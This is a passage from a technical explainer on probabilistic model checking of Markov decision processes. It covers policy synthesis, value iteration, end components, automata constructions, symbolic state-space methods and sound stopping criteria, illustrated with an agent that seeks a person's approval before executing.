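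The families are difficult to use. Baier and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm works only when the leading automaton is deterministic, and the approval codes rule out a singly exponential translation from LTL into that form. It is not known whether a checker can handle the general form in polynomial time. Until someone finds such an algorithm, the families are most promising for properties already given in the deterministic form, such as those a learning algorithm has inferred from examples.

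## What changes when the system can choose its actions?

On an MDP, the probability that a formula holds depends on the policy, so a model checker computes the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies. Their meaning depends on who chooses the actions.

In *verification*, the choices are made by something the designers do not control, such as an environment or an unknown controller, so the requirement has to hold in the worst case. The checker compares the lowest probability of φ with 0.95 to verify P≥0.95[φ], and the highest with 0.05 to verify P≤0.05[φ]. In *synthesis*, the system itself makes the choices, and the checker searches for the policy that maximizes the probability of φ. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call this the possibly more ambitious problem, because the answer is a working policy or evidence that none exists.

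*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) illustrates both uses with a robot on a grid of six squares. A verifier might ask whether the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever moves it picks. A designer might ask for the moves that give the robot the highest probability of reaching the goal without entering a hazardous square.

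One algorithm is enough for both uses. Every run satisfies either φ or ¬φ, so

lowest probability of φ = 1 − highest probability of ¬φ.

An MDP has only one decision-maker. If the agent chooses when to ask and the person chooses how to answer, the highest probability of success in the MDP is the one they can achieve by cooperating. Finding what the agent can guarantee whatever the person does requires a *stochastic game*, a model in which different players control different choices.

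Synthesis also assumes that the policy can see the current state. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) uses the Monty Hall problem to show what can go wrong with this assumption. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a swap. In the natural MDP, the state records whether the contestant has picked the car, so a policy can keep the door when it hides the car and swap otherwise, winning with probability 1. A real contestant does not know the state, and the best available policy, always swapping, wins with probability 2/3. Models that limit what the policy can see are called *partially observable* MDPs, and they are much harder to analyse. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy has a positive probability of visiting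 a given set of states infinitely often.

### The agent with choices

Suppose the agent in "work" can choose between three actions. It can ask, execute or wait, which takes it with certainty to "ask", to "execute" or back to "work". Everything else stays the same: the person approves with probability 0.5, and an execution does harm with probability 0.02. Here are four policies and the probabilities they give to three requirements and to their conjunction:

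| Policy | G ¬harm | F done | F(ask ∧ X execute) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait forever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| execute at once | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| ask until the person approves | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| ask once and, if refused, wait forever | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

The probability of an approved execution was 9/11 on the Markov chain, which fixed how often the agent asks. When the agent can choose its actions, this probability ranges from 0 to 1, depending on its policy. An agent can therefore obtain approval with probability 1, but a verifier who doesn't know the policy can't guarantee any positive probability of approval.

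The probability of harm ranges from 0 to 0.02, depending on the policy. Only policies that almost surely stay in "work" forever achieve 0, because every question has an even chance of leading to an execution, and every execution has a 2% risk of harm. So maximising the probability of G ¬harm produces an agent that does nothing. An agent that waits forever also satisfies the safety version of the approval rule, G(work → X ¬execute), because it never executes without approval.

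Adding a liveness formula fixes this. Waiting forever satisfies G ¬harm with probability 1 but G ¬harm ∧ F done with probability 0, and the highest probability any policy achieves for the combined formula is 0.98. However, executing at once and asking first both achieve this maximum. If the designer also adds F(ask ∧ X execute), the maximum is still 0.98, but only policies that almost surely obtain approval reach it. Obtaining approval only delays the agent here, and none of the three formulas measures delay.

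In verification, the "wait" action causes the opposite problem. The lowest probability of F done is 0, because an unknown controller might wait forever. If the designers know that the controller will eventually act, they can restrict the analysis to *fair* policies, which do not wait forever, and the lowest probability rises to 0.98.

### The best chance of reaching a state

The basic computation finds the highest probability of reaching a set of target states. Let x(s) be this probability from state s. It is 1 in a target state and 0 in a state from which no target is reachable. In any other state, the best policy takes the best action, so

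x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

Forejt and colleagues work through a variant of their system with two ways of doing a task. The risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and returns the system to the start with probability 0.6. The equation for the highest probability of success is

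x = max{0.5, 0.3 + 0.6x}.

*Value iteration* starts from x = 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, which gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.66, 0.696, approaching 0.75. The risky procedure is better in the first round, because 0.5 is higher than 0.3 when the system has only one attempt. From the second round on, the safe procedure is better, because it usually leaves the system another attempt. Deciding when to stop iterating is difficult, and a later section covers it.

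*Linear programming* gives the exact answer. It finds the smallest x that is at least as large as the value of each action. Here that means minimising x subject to x ≥ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.3 + 0.6x, and the solution is again 0.75. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but in practice the method does not scale to large models. Forejt and colleagues left it out of their comparison on models with 166,000 to 1.9 million states, where the slowest run of value iteration took under 11 minutes.

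Actions that lead back to the same state need care. For the agent and F done, the equation for "work" is

x(work) = max{x(ask), x(execute), x(work)},

where the last term comes from waiting. The right answer is 0.98, but every number from 0.98 to 1 solves the equations. Baier and colleagues state that the solution is unique once the states that cannot reach the target have the value 0, and the agent is a counterexample. The highest probabilities are the *least* solution, as Forejt and colleagues say, and both value iteration from 0 and linear programming find it.

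Choosing a policy from the correct values can also go wrong. In "work", asking, executing and waiting all appear to have the value 0.98, but an agent that always waits never finishes. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording the policy during value iteration and changing an action only when the new one is strictly better.

### End components

The counterpart of a bottom component on an MDP is an *end component*, which consists of a set of states and, for each of them, at least one allowed action, such that

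- the allowed actions never lead out of the set, and
- every state in the set can reach every other through allowed actions.

The agent's MDP has three end components: "work" with the action "wait", "done", and "harm". The states "work" and "ask" do not form an end component together, because a question may lead to "execute".

Unlike a bottom component, an end component may have exits. The agent can leave "work" at any time. But a policy can keep the system in an end component forever, and if it picks at random among the component's allowed actions, the system almost surely visits every state there infinitely often.

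Under any policy, even one with unlimited memory, a run almost surely settles in an end component. To see why, take the set of states that the run visits infinitely often and, in each state, the actions that the policy picks infinitely often. Suppose it picks action a in state s infinitely often, and a leads to state t with probability p > 0. Each time, the run moves to t with probability p, regardless of its history. The probability that it misses t on the next k occasions is (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. So the run almost surely moves to t infinitely often, and t belongs to the set. Since there are only finitely many combinations of s, a and t, this almost surely holds for all of them at once, so the actions never lead out of the set.

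We still have to show that the states can reach one another. From some point on, the run visits only these states, uses only these actions, and keeps returning to each state. So after any visit to s it later visits t, and the part of the run in between is a path from s to t.

### From a formula to a policy

To find the highest probability of an LTL formula φ, a checker translates φ into a deterministic Rabin automaton and forms its product with the MDP, as it would with a Markov chain. The product is also an MDP, with the same actions as the original. An end component of the product, like a bottom component, is *accepting* if, for at least one of the automaton's pairs (L, U), it contains a U-state and no L-state. The highest probability of φ equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

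A policy that reaches an accepting end component can stay there and visit all of the component's states infinitely often, which satisfies φ almost surely. No policy can satisfy φ with a higher probability than the maximum probability of reaching such a component, because a run that satisfies φ eventually stays in one with probability 1.

An MDP can have exponentially many end components, so the checker should not list them all. Baier and colleagues describe a method that uses *maximal* end components, which are not contained in any larger one. There are at most as many of these as states. To find them, the checker divides the graph into parts whose states can all reach one another, deletes every action that might lead out of its part, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. An accepting end component may lie inside a larger one that contains an L-state, so for each pair (L, U) the checker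 first deletes the L-states. It then finds the maximal end components of what remains and keeps those with a U-state.

For an approved execution, the automaton from the previous section has the states q₀, q₁ and q₂, where q₂ means that one has happened. In the product with the agent's MDP, the end components are (work, q₀) with the action "wait", and the pairs of "done" and "harm" with q₀ and q₂. Only (done, q₂) and (harm, q₂) are accepting. Writing p(work) and p(ask) for the highest probabilities of reaching one of them from (work, q₀) and (ask, q₁), we get

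p(work) = max{p(ask), 0, p(work)} and p(ask) = 0.5 + 0.5 p(work),

where the 0 comes from executing without approval. The solution is 1 for both, and the policy is to ask every time. For the lowest probability, the checker maximises the probability of the negated formula. The agent already starts in an end component that is accepting for the negation, (work, q₀), so that probability is 1 and the lowest probability of an approved execution is 0.

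### Why a policy may need memory

When the goal is to reach a target, some optimal policy chooses each action from the current state alone, without randomness. This is not true of LTL formulas in general. For example, a robot might be in a hall with two doors, one leading to a room where a is true and the other to a room where b is true. From either room, it returns to the hall. The formula G F a ∧ G F b requires it to visit both rooms infinitely often. A policy that always takes the same door fails. Alternating between the doors works, but the policy must then remember which room the robot visited last.

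The automaton can store the history that the policy needs. For this formula, it waits until it reads a, then waits until it reads b, then enters an accepting state and starts again. In the product, the hall appears as two states, "hall, waiting for a" and "hall, waiting for b". The best policy takes the door to a in the first and the door to b in the second. It needs no memory in the product, because each product state already contains the relevant part of the history. To use the policy on the real robot, we run the automaton alongside it and look up the action for the current pair of robot and automaton states. Optimal policies for LTL therefore never need more memory states than the automaton has.

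Tossing a coin in the hall to choose a door would also work for this formula, since the robot would almost surely visit both rooms infinitely often. But randomness cannot always replace memory. The formula F a ∧ F G ¬a requires the robot to visit the first room and eventually stop going there. A memoryless robot with any chance of taking that door will almost surely take it infinitely often, and one with no chance of taking it will never visit the room. So every memoryless policy satisfies the formula with probability 0, while the policy "go there once, then always take the other door" satisfies it with probability 1.

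### Automata that may guess

Deterministic automata always give the right answer, but they can be large. A nondeterministic automaton can be smaller, and since the policy of an MDP already chooses actions, it could also make the automaton's guesses. However, the computed probability can be too low if the right guess depends on the future.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a Büchi automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but has to guess each symbol before it comes. If a fair coin produces the symbols, the true probability of acceptance is 1, but any policy almost surely guesses wrong at some point, so the product gives 0. The product never gives too high a probability, because a successful series of guesses proves that the automaton accepts the run. Hahn and colleagues call an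 automaton *good for MDPs* if the product gives the true highest probability on every finite MDP. *Good-for-games* automata, which can make their guesses without seeing the future even when an opponent chooses the input, have this property.

Many tools use *limit-deterministic* Büchi automata, which have an initial part that may be nondeterministic and a final part that is deterministic. All the accepting states are in the final part, and the automaton cannot leave that part once it enters. For F G p, the automaton can stay in the initial part for any length of time and then jump to the final part, where it fails if p ever becomes false. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the jump becomes an extra action in the product, one that changes the automaton's state and leaves the system where it is. The policy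 doesn't have to predict anything, because it can wait to jump until the run is in an end component where it can keep p true forever.

A limit-deterministic automaton can still give the wrong maximum probability. The guessing automaton for an approved execution from the previous section is limit-deterministic, because it makes no more guesses once it reaches its accepting state. But its product with the agent's MDP gives a maximum probability of 0.5, when the true value is 1. The usual constructions from LTL avoid automata with this problem.

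Vardi noted in 1985 that a limited form of nondeterminism is harmless in probabilistic model checking, and Courcoubetis and Yannakakis found a simple way to turn any Büchi automaton with n states into an "almost deterministic" one with 2^O(n) states. Hahn and colleagues widened the choice of suitable automata by proving that an automaton is good for MDPs if it can imitate, move by move, another automaton that is good for MDPs and expresses the same property. They used this result to construct "slim" automata, which never have more than two moves to choose from. The two-move limit is mainly useful when a program has to learn a policy without a model, because each extra option gives the program another way to choose wrongly.

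### Making the automata smaller

The product can have as many states as the MDP and the automaton multiplied together, so a smaller automaton makes every later step cheaper. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, found a way to shrink automata that are good for MDPs. Finding the smallest one is PSPACE-hard, so they take a detour that needs only polynomial time:

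1. Write each guess into the input as an extra symbol, which makes the automaton deterministic.
2. Swap the roles of acceptance and rejection, so that the automaton expresses the opposite property.
3. Apply a known fast method for minimising good-for-games automata of this kind.
4. Swap the roles back, and let the automaton make any remaining choices at random.

The random choices are harmless because the resulting automaton accepts every input with probability 0 or 1. The policy still chooses the extra symbols from the first step.

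Weinhuber and colleagues tested the method on automata from Owl, an established translation tool, and on slim automata. These are the numbers of states for some of their formulas:

| Requirement | Owl | Owl, reduced | Slim | Slim, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinitely often, a holds and b holds eight steps later | 256 | 256 | 257 | 130 |
| every message leads to an acknowledgement that arrives within eight steps | 261 | 21 | 1,277 | 146 |
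| a chain of six nested "until" operators after each trigger | 433 | 249 | 1,425 | 753 |

The gains vary a lot, and the method did not reduce Owl's automaton on the first formula. On the last formula, reducing Owl's automaton took 28 seconds and reducing the slim automaton took 163 seconds.

For formulas of the form G F φ, where a finite stretch of the run is enough to satisfy φ, Weinhuber and colleagues skip the reduction and build a small automaton directly. For example, a deterministic automaton for "infinitely often, a holds and b holds ten steps later" must track which of the last ten positions satisfied a, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. The direct construction tracks one occurrence of a at a time and can drop it and start again at any moment. It can safely miss a match because any run that satisfies the formula contains infinitely many more. This automaton has 11 states and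 took 0.09 seconds to build, compared with 1,024 states and 24 seconds for Owl followed by the reduction. In general, the direct construction is singly exponential in the length of φ, whereas the usual ones can be doubly exponential.

### The cost of long formulas

No such improvement is possible for LTL in general. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that deciding whether an LTL formula has probability 1 under every policy is complete for doubly exponential time. Their algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula and quadratic in the size of the MDP. Some problems solvable in doubly exponential time provably cannot be solved much faster, so the lower bound does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

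On Markov chains, the same question can be answered in only singly exponential time. The method that rewrites the formula and the chain together requires each subformula to have a fixed probability in each state. In an MDP, the probability of X execute from "work" depends on the policy, which may choose different actions on different visits.

Checking is usually easier than the doubly exponential worst case suggests. Formulas are usually short, as in classical LTL checking, and Forejt and colleagues add that in practice the automaton is also much smaller than the model. Many requirements need no automaton. For formulas with a single temporal operator, such as F harm or ¬execute U ask, the checker can compute the highest and lowest probabilities on the original MDP in polynomial time. For longer formulas, the worst case is still doubly exponential with automata that are good for MDPs, but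 Weinhuber and colleagues describe their practical advantage over deterministic automata as enormous.

### Several requirements at once

A designer may want to bound several probabilities separately instead of maximising the probability of one conjunction. *Multi-objective* model checking asks whether a single policy can meet all the bounds. Suppose the agent should satisfy P≥0.99[G ¬harm] and P≥0.5[F done]. Waiting forever meets the first bound and executing at once meets the second, but no policy meets both, because an agent that executes with probability e does harm with probability 0.02e and finishes with probability 0.98e. The first bound therefore requires e ≤ 0.5 and the second e ≥ 0.51. If the designer lowers the second bound to 0.45, the policy "ask once and, if refused, wait forever" meets both.

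Forejt and colleagues solve such problems by forming the product of the MDP with one automaton for each formula and then solving a system of linear inequalities. The unknowns are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Arrivals at a state must balance departures, and the probability of ending in a given final state is the expected number of arrivals there. The resulting policy may need randomness as well as memory. If the designer tightens the safety bound to P≥0.9905[G ¬harm] and keeps P≥0.45[F done], e has to lie between about 0.46 and 0.475. Without randomising, the agent can only achieve values of e of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on up to 1, depending on how many refusals it accepts before it gives up. It can meet both bounds by executing at once with probability 0.47 and otherwise waiting forever.

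## How are systems with billions of states checked?

Because of state explosion, even small components can combine into a huge model. Ten copies of the five-state agent have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combined states, and fifteen copies have more than 30 billion. A single 32-bit counter has over four billion values. Storing one eight-byte probability for every state of the fifteen agents would take 244 gigabytes, and the transitions would need additional memory.

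Each remedy relies on some special feature of the system, such as regularity or interchangeable components, and helps little without it.

### Binary decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* (BDD) stores a set of states as a chart of yes-or-no questions, without listing the states. The checker first encodes each state as a row of bits. The agent's five states need three bits, and we can choose the encoding so that the first bit is 1 in "execute" and 0 in the other states. The set of states in which at most one of three agents is executing then depends on only three bits:

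| Node | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Is agent 1 executing? | go to B | go to C |
| B | Is agent 2 executing? | in the set | go to D |
| C | Is agent 2 executing? | go to D | not in the set |
| D | Is agent 3 executing? | in the set | not in the set |

Two rules keep the diagram small. If two nodes contain the same question and have the same outcomes, the program merges them, so B and C share D. If both answers to a question lead to the same place, the program removes the question, so the diagram has no question about agent 3 when agents 1 and 2 are both idle. For n agents this diagram has 2n − 2 nodes, so a hundred agents need 198 nodes, although more than 10⁶¹ combined states satisfy the condition.

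A program can also compute with sets stored as diagrams. To intersect two sets, it splits both diagrams on their first question, intersects the two "no" parts and the two "yes" parts separately, and joins the results. It stores the result for each pair of nodes, so the work is at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, however many states they represent. Miner and Parker explain in *Symbolic Representations and Analysis of Large Probabilistic Systems* that each set has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order of the questions, which makes it easy to tell whether two sets are equal.

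These operations are enough for the fixed-point computations of CTL model checking. The checker stores the possible steps as a set of pairs, using one group of bits for the current state and another for the next. To find all reachable states, it starts with the initial state, adds all successors of the current set in one operation, and repeats this until the diagram stops changing. In 1990, *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*, by Burch, Clarke and three colleagues, reported results for systems of that size, a hundred trillion times the million or so states that a checker could handle by storing each one separately.

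The order of the questions can determine whether the diagram is small enough to use. Take the set of states in which two 20-bit numbers are equal. If the questions cover the first bit of each number, then the second bit of each, and so on, the diagram needs 60 nodes. If they cover all the bits of one number first, the diagram has to distinguish every possible value of that number, which takes about three million nodes. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools use rules of thumb. Some functions, such as integer multiplication, need exponentially large diagrams in every order.

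### From sets to probabilities

A Markov chain's transition matrix can contain more than two different numbers, so we store it in a *multi-terminal* BDD (MTBDD), which has a number at the end of each path. To look up a matrix entry, we follow the bits of its row and column, usually alternating between the two. In a matrix with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 3, the entry in row 1 (binary 01) and column 3 (binary 11) is at the end of the path 0, 1, 1, 1. Identical blocks of the matrix share one part of the diagram, so the matrix of a system with many similar components can take very little space.

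MTBDDs work better for qualitative questions than for quantitative ones. Plain BDDs are enough for the graph searches that find the states with probability exactly 0 or 1. *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2004) reports that researchers have verified systems with more than 10³⁰ states this way. To compute other probabilities, the checker also needs a vector with one number per state, which it updates in every round of the calculation. After a few rounds, the vector may contain many different numbers in no regular pattern. Its diagram then has few identical parts to merge and can grow extremely large, even if the matrix's diagram stays small. Solving the equations by Gaussian elimination is no better, because changing individual rows destroys the matrix's regularity.

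PRISM, a probabilistic model checker developed at the University of Birmingham, addresses this with a *hybrid* method. It keeps the matrix in an MTBDD but stores the vector as an ordinary array. Multiplying the matrix by the vector uses each matrix entry once, in any order, so PRISM can use the entries as it finds them in the diagram. Labels on the nodes let it skip unreachable states, which would otherwise take up space in the array. To save time, it also stores some small blocks of the matrix explicitly.

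The three authors compared the hybrid method with a pure MTBDD method and with a *sparse matrix*, which lists all the nonzero entries. Their models were a factory, a ring of processes that recovers from faults, and a protocol in which processes jointly toss a coin. These are the average times per round on a 450 MHz computer with 1 GB of memory, where a dash means that the method could not handle the model:

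| Model | States | MTBDD | Sparse matrix | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factory | 58,400 | 45.5 s | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |
| factory | 2.5 million | – | 2.85 s | 3.09 s |
| factory | 41.6 million | – | – | 61.9 s |
| ring | 32,768 | 13.2 s | 1.40 s | 0.80 s |
| coin | 2.4 million | 1.01 s | 1.04 s | 3.02 s |
| coin | 5.2 billion | 8.38 s | – | – |

For the factory with 2.5 million states, the sparse matrix used about 290 MB and the hybrid one less than 1 MB. With the hybrid method, the array became the bottleneck because it still needs an entry for every reachable state. Only the pure MTBDD method could handle the coin protocol with 5.2 billion states, which has few distinct probabilities and keeps the vector regular. The same method took five times as long per round on a factory with 58,400 states, so the number of states is a poor guide to whether a model is tractable.

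### Interchangeable components

If all the agents are identical, it often doesn't matter which of them is asking and which is executing. The checker can then record only how many agents are in each state. For N agents with M states each, this reduces the number of combined states from Mᴺ to the binomial coefficient C(M + N − 1, N). For ten agents with five states each, the number falls from 9.8 million to 1,001.

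This *symmetry reduction* requires that swapping any two components leaves both the system's behaviour and the formula's meaning unchanged. For example, the formula can be "no agent ever does harm", but not "agent 3 never does harm".

A checker that stores states one by one can sort the components of each new state into a standard order. With diagrams this is harder, since the states are never listed. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking*, first build the MTBDD for the full model and then sort all its states at once. They use bubble sort, normally a slow method, because it only swaps neighbouring components, whose bits are close together in the diagram. They tested it on the coin protocol and on a protocol for Byzantine agreement, in which processes must agree even if some of them misbehave:

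| Protocol | Processes | States | States after reduction | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 10 | 2.8 billion | 136,708 | 7.7 hours | 7 minutes |
| coin | 16 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 million | over 24 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Byzantine | 12 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 3.3 million | 24 minutes | 57 seconds |
| Byzantine | 20 | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 91 million | out of memory | 12 minutes |

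Building and sorting the largest of these models took another 29 minutes. Sorting also removes some of the regularity that keeps diagrams small. For a file-sharing protocol with four components, the number of states fell by a factor of 20, but the diagram grew from 2,735 nodes to 28,684. Checking was still about four times as fast. The researchers had to identify the symmetries by hand.

### States that behave alike

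Symmetry is one reason two states can be equivalent. More generally, two states of a Markov chain are *bisimilar* if they satisfy the same atomic propositions and have the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. Suppose the agent counts its refusals but never acts on the count. Then "work, one refusal" and "work, two refusals" are bisimilar, and merging all such states turns an infinite chain back into one with five states.

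On a finite chain, a checker finds the classes by first grouping the states with the same atomic propositions. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. The merged chain gives the same result as the original for every PCTL* formula, and therefore for every probabilistic LTL formula.

Bisimulation is often too strict to help. If the person approves with probability 0.5 after one refusal but 0.499 after two, those two states are no longer bisimilar, even if the formula doesn't depend on approval.

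*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) instead simplifies a Markov chain for one formula. Take G(a → F b), which requires every a to be followed by a b. Its automaton only has to track whether some a has not yet been followed by a b. Reading a and then b leaves it in the same state as reading b alone, so a single step can replace the two. The new step's probability is the product of the old ones. The method also checks that a shortcut doesn't skip a visit to an automaton state that matters for acceptance. Once every step into a state has such a replacement, the method can remove that state. In the paper's example, this reduces a chain from six states to four, although no two of the six are bisimilar.

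Matsumoto and colleagues compared their program with Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and found it up to 18 times faster. The largest speed-up was on a contract-signing protocol, where the time fell from 6.74 seconds to 0.37. This was mainly because the program itself formed the product with the automaton and passed Storm a model with fewer labels. The shortcuts were not responsible, since the program took only 0.34 seconds with them switched off.

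The shortcuts reduced a much larger model, of a circuit built from unreliable components, from 18.8 million states to 7.9 million and cut the total time from 1,065 seconds to 493, whereas bisimulation saved only about 7 seconds. But the shortcuts can also slow checking down, because removing a state may require a new step for every pair of steps into and out of it. In a leader election protocol, removing 17 states increased the number of transitions in the product from 5,268 to 132,103, and the total time rose from 0.04 seconds to 0.44. Matsumoto and colleagues' method applies only to Markov chains, not to MDPs.

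### Abstraction refinement

A checker can also merge states that are not equivalent, as long as it can tell when it has merged too many. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues published a method for this in 2000, called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. Without probabilities, it works as a loop:

1. Divide the states into groups, and build an abstract model with a step from one group to another whenever some state in the first has a step to some state in the second.
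2. Check the requirement on the abstract model. Every run of the real model has a counterpart there, so if all abstract runs satisfy the requirement, all real ones do too.
3. If the check fails, test whether the real model can follow the counterexample. If it can, the error is real.
4. If it can't, split the group where the counterexample breaks down, and return to step 2.

Suppose an agent may execute only after receiving approval, and it also has a counter that runs up to a million. The first abstract model might ignore both the approval and the counter. It then contains a run that goes straight from "work" to "execute", because some "work" states have approval and can lead to "execute". The real agent can't follow this run, since the agent starts without approval. The checker therefore splits "work" into states with and without approval. In the new model, every execution comes after an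 approval, so the requirement holds, and the checker never had to track the counter. The method works less well when the requirement depends on many details, since the abstract model may grow almost as large as the real one.

A counterexample to a probabilistic property usually needs more than one run. The original Markov chain agent violates P≤0.01[F harm] because its probability of harm is 0.02. Its most likely path to harm is work, ask, execute, harm, with probability 0.009, which is within the bound. Adding the path work, execute, harm, with probability 0.002, brings the total to 0.011, which exceeds the bound. A counterexample to P≤0.019[F harm] needs at least eight such paths. No finite set of paths is enough for P<0.02[F harm], because it takes infinitely many paths for the total to reach 0.02.

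This complicates the loop, because some runs in a counterexample may be real while others exist only in the abstract model. Merged states may also have different transition probabilities. One solution is to treat the choice between the states in a group as an action, which turns the abstract model into an MDP. The real probability then lies between the MDP's lowest and highest probabilities, and the checker splits groups until these bounds are tight enough to decide the requirement. RAPTURE was an early tool based on abstraction and refinement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe it as checking a subset of PCTL on MDPs.

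### Exploring part of the model

*Bounded model checking* looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length k. It encodes "some run violates the requirement within k steps" as a large propositional formula and passes it to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If there is no solution, the checker can increase k. The method is good at finding short counterexamples, but finding none doesn't rule out longer ones unless k is known to be large enough.

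Exploring part of a probabilistic model's state space gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target. The agent does harm within three steps with probability 0.011, which refutes P≤0.01[F harm] but does not prove P≤0.03[F harm]. *Bounded Model Checking for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) applies this idea to programs whose full models may be infinite. Its prototype explored a million states at a time and found useful lower bounds in all but two of the case studies.

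*Partial exploration* adds an upper bound by assuming that every unexplored state reaches the target with probability 1. Suppose again that the agent counts its refusals without limit, which makes its chain infinite, and that the checker explores only the states with up to nine refusals. The agent leaves these states with probability 0.45¹⁰, or about 0.0003, so its probability of harm is between 0.01999 and 0.02034.

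*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for MDPs that can simulate a path from the initial state, build new states as it reaches them, and update both bounds along the path. It repeats this until the bounds for the initial state are close enough. The current bounds can guide the simulation, for example towards actions with high upper bounds, which might still turn out to be the best. End components can stop the upper bounds from falling. If the agent can wait in "work", for example, the upper bound for "work" stays at 1, because waiting leads back to a state whose upper bound is 1. The algorithm looks for end components as it goes and adjusts the model to prevent this. Although it chooses paths at random, its bounds are certain when the transition probabilities are known, unlike an estimate from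 simulation alone, which a later section discusses.

On some models, this algorithm needs to build only a small fraction of the states. *Of Cores* (2019) describes such a fraction as a *core*, a set of states that the system leaves with probability less than a chosen ε, and finds that the savings depend on the structure of the model. If the probability is spread evenly over a huge number of states, every core is large. Checking a very rare event requires a very small ε, which also makes the core larger. In *Playing Games with your PET* (2024), Meggendorfer and Weininger extended their Partial Exploration Tool to stochastic games, where it outperformed even tools that don't guarantee the accuracy of their results.

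### The tools and their reach

A 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues names PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as mature general-purpose tools. PRISM users can choose between the MTBDD, sparse-matrix and hybrid methods. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that Storm's sparse engine and mcsta, the Modest toolset's explicit-state model checker, build the complete state space before computing any probabilities. Their memory use therefore grows with the number of states, even if the model is very regular.

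According to Brázdil and colleagues, standard value iteration runs out of time or memory on systems with more than a few million states. This limit is rough, since Storm checked the circuit with 18.8 million states in about 18 minutes in Matsumoto and colleagues' tests. Published results for much larger models mostly come from protocols with a regular structure. For Bluetooth, researchers built and analysed several Markov chains with more than 10 billion states each to compare variants of the protocol and test how much their modelling assumptions affected the results.

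## Can the computed probabilities be trusted?

A mathematically correct algorithm can still return a wrong number. Value iteration approaches the right probability as the number of rounds grows, but a program has to stop, and it usually does so once a round changes no value by more than a small threshold, often 10⁻⁶. This rule can fail badly, even on a Markov chain with three states. In one such chain, the system moves from the initial state to "goal" with probability 10⁻⁷ and to "fail" with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays where it is. The two exits are equally likely, so the probability of reaching "goal" is 0.5.

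Value iteration starts from 0, and its first round raises the value to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the threshold, so the program stops and returns 10⁻⁷. A *relative* rule, which stops once the change is less than a millionth of the value, gives a result closer to the true value but still far from it. After k rounds the value is 0.5 × (1 − qᵏ), where q = 1 − 2·10⁻⁷, and the next round adds 10⁻⁷ × qᵏ. Under this rule, the program stops after about 912,000 rounds, when qᵏ has fallen to 5/6, and returns 0.083.

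*Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) reports that model checkers relied on such rules for roughly a decade, until Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that the rules do not guarantee the requested accuracy. In *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), Quatmann and Katoen ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP where the highest probability of reaching the target is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both tools returned 0.7248. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell how low to set it.

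Slow models also arise in practice, for example when someone wants a conditional probability, such as the probability that an execution had approval, given that it did harm. A standard method sends every run that can no longer meet the condition back to the start. If harm is very rare, a typical run repeats this loop a huge number of times before leaving it, like a run of the three-state chain. In *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) count models with such loops among the most challenging for value iteration. Their method avoids the loops and was up to several orders of magnitude faster.

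### Closing in from both sides

*Interval iteration* adds an upper bound. After a graph search has fixed the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, it runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true probability lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close and return the midpoint. On the three-state chain, the bounds after k rounds are 0.5 − 0.5qᵏ and 0.5 + 0.5qᵏ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10⁻⁶ takes about 66 million rounds.

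On an MDP, the upper bound can get stuck. Take the agent that can ask, execute or wait in "work", and consider its highest probability of harm. An execution does harm with probability 0.02, so the equations are

x(work) = max{x(ask), 0.02, x(work)} and x(ask) = 0.5 x(work) + 0.01.

As with F done earlier, waiting gives the equations many solutions. Here, every value of x(work) from 0.02 to 1 is a solution. The lower bound reaches the correct value, 0.02, after two rounds. The upper bound starts at 1, which is also a solution, so it stays there. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) calls such a false solution a spurious fixpoint.

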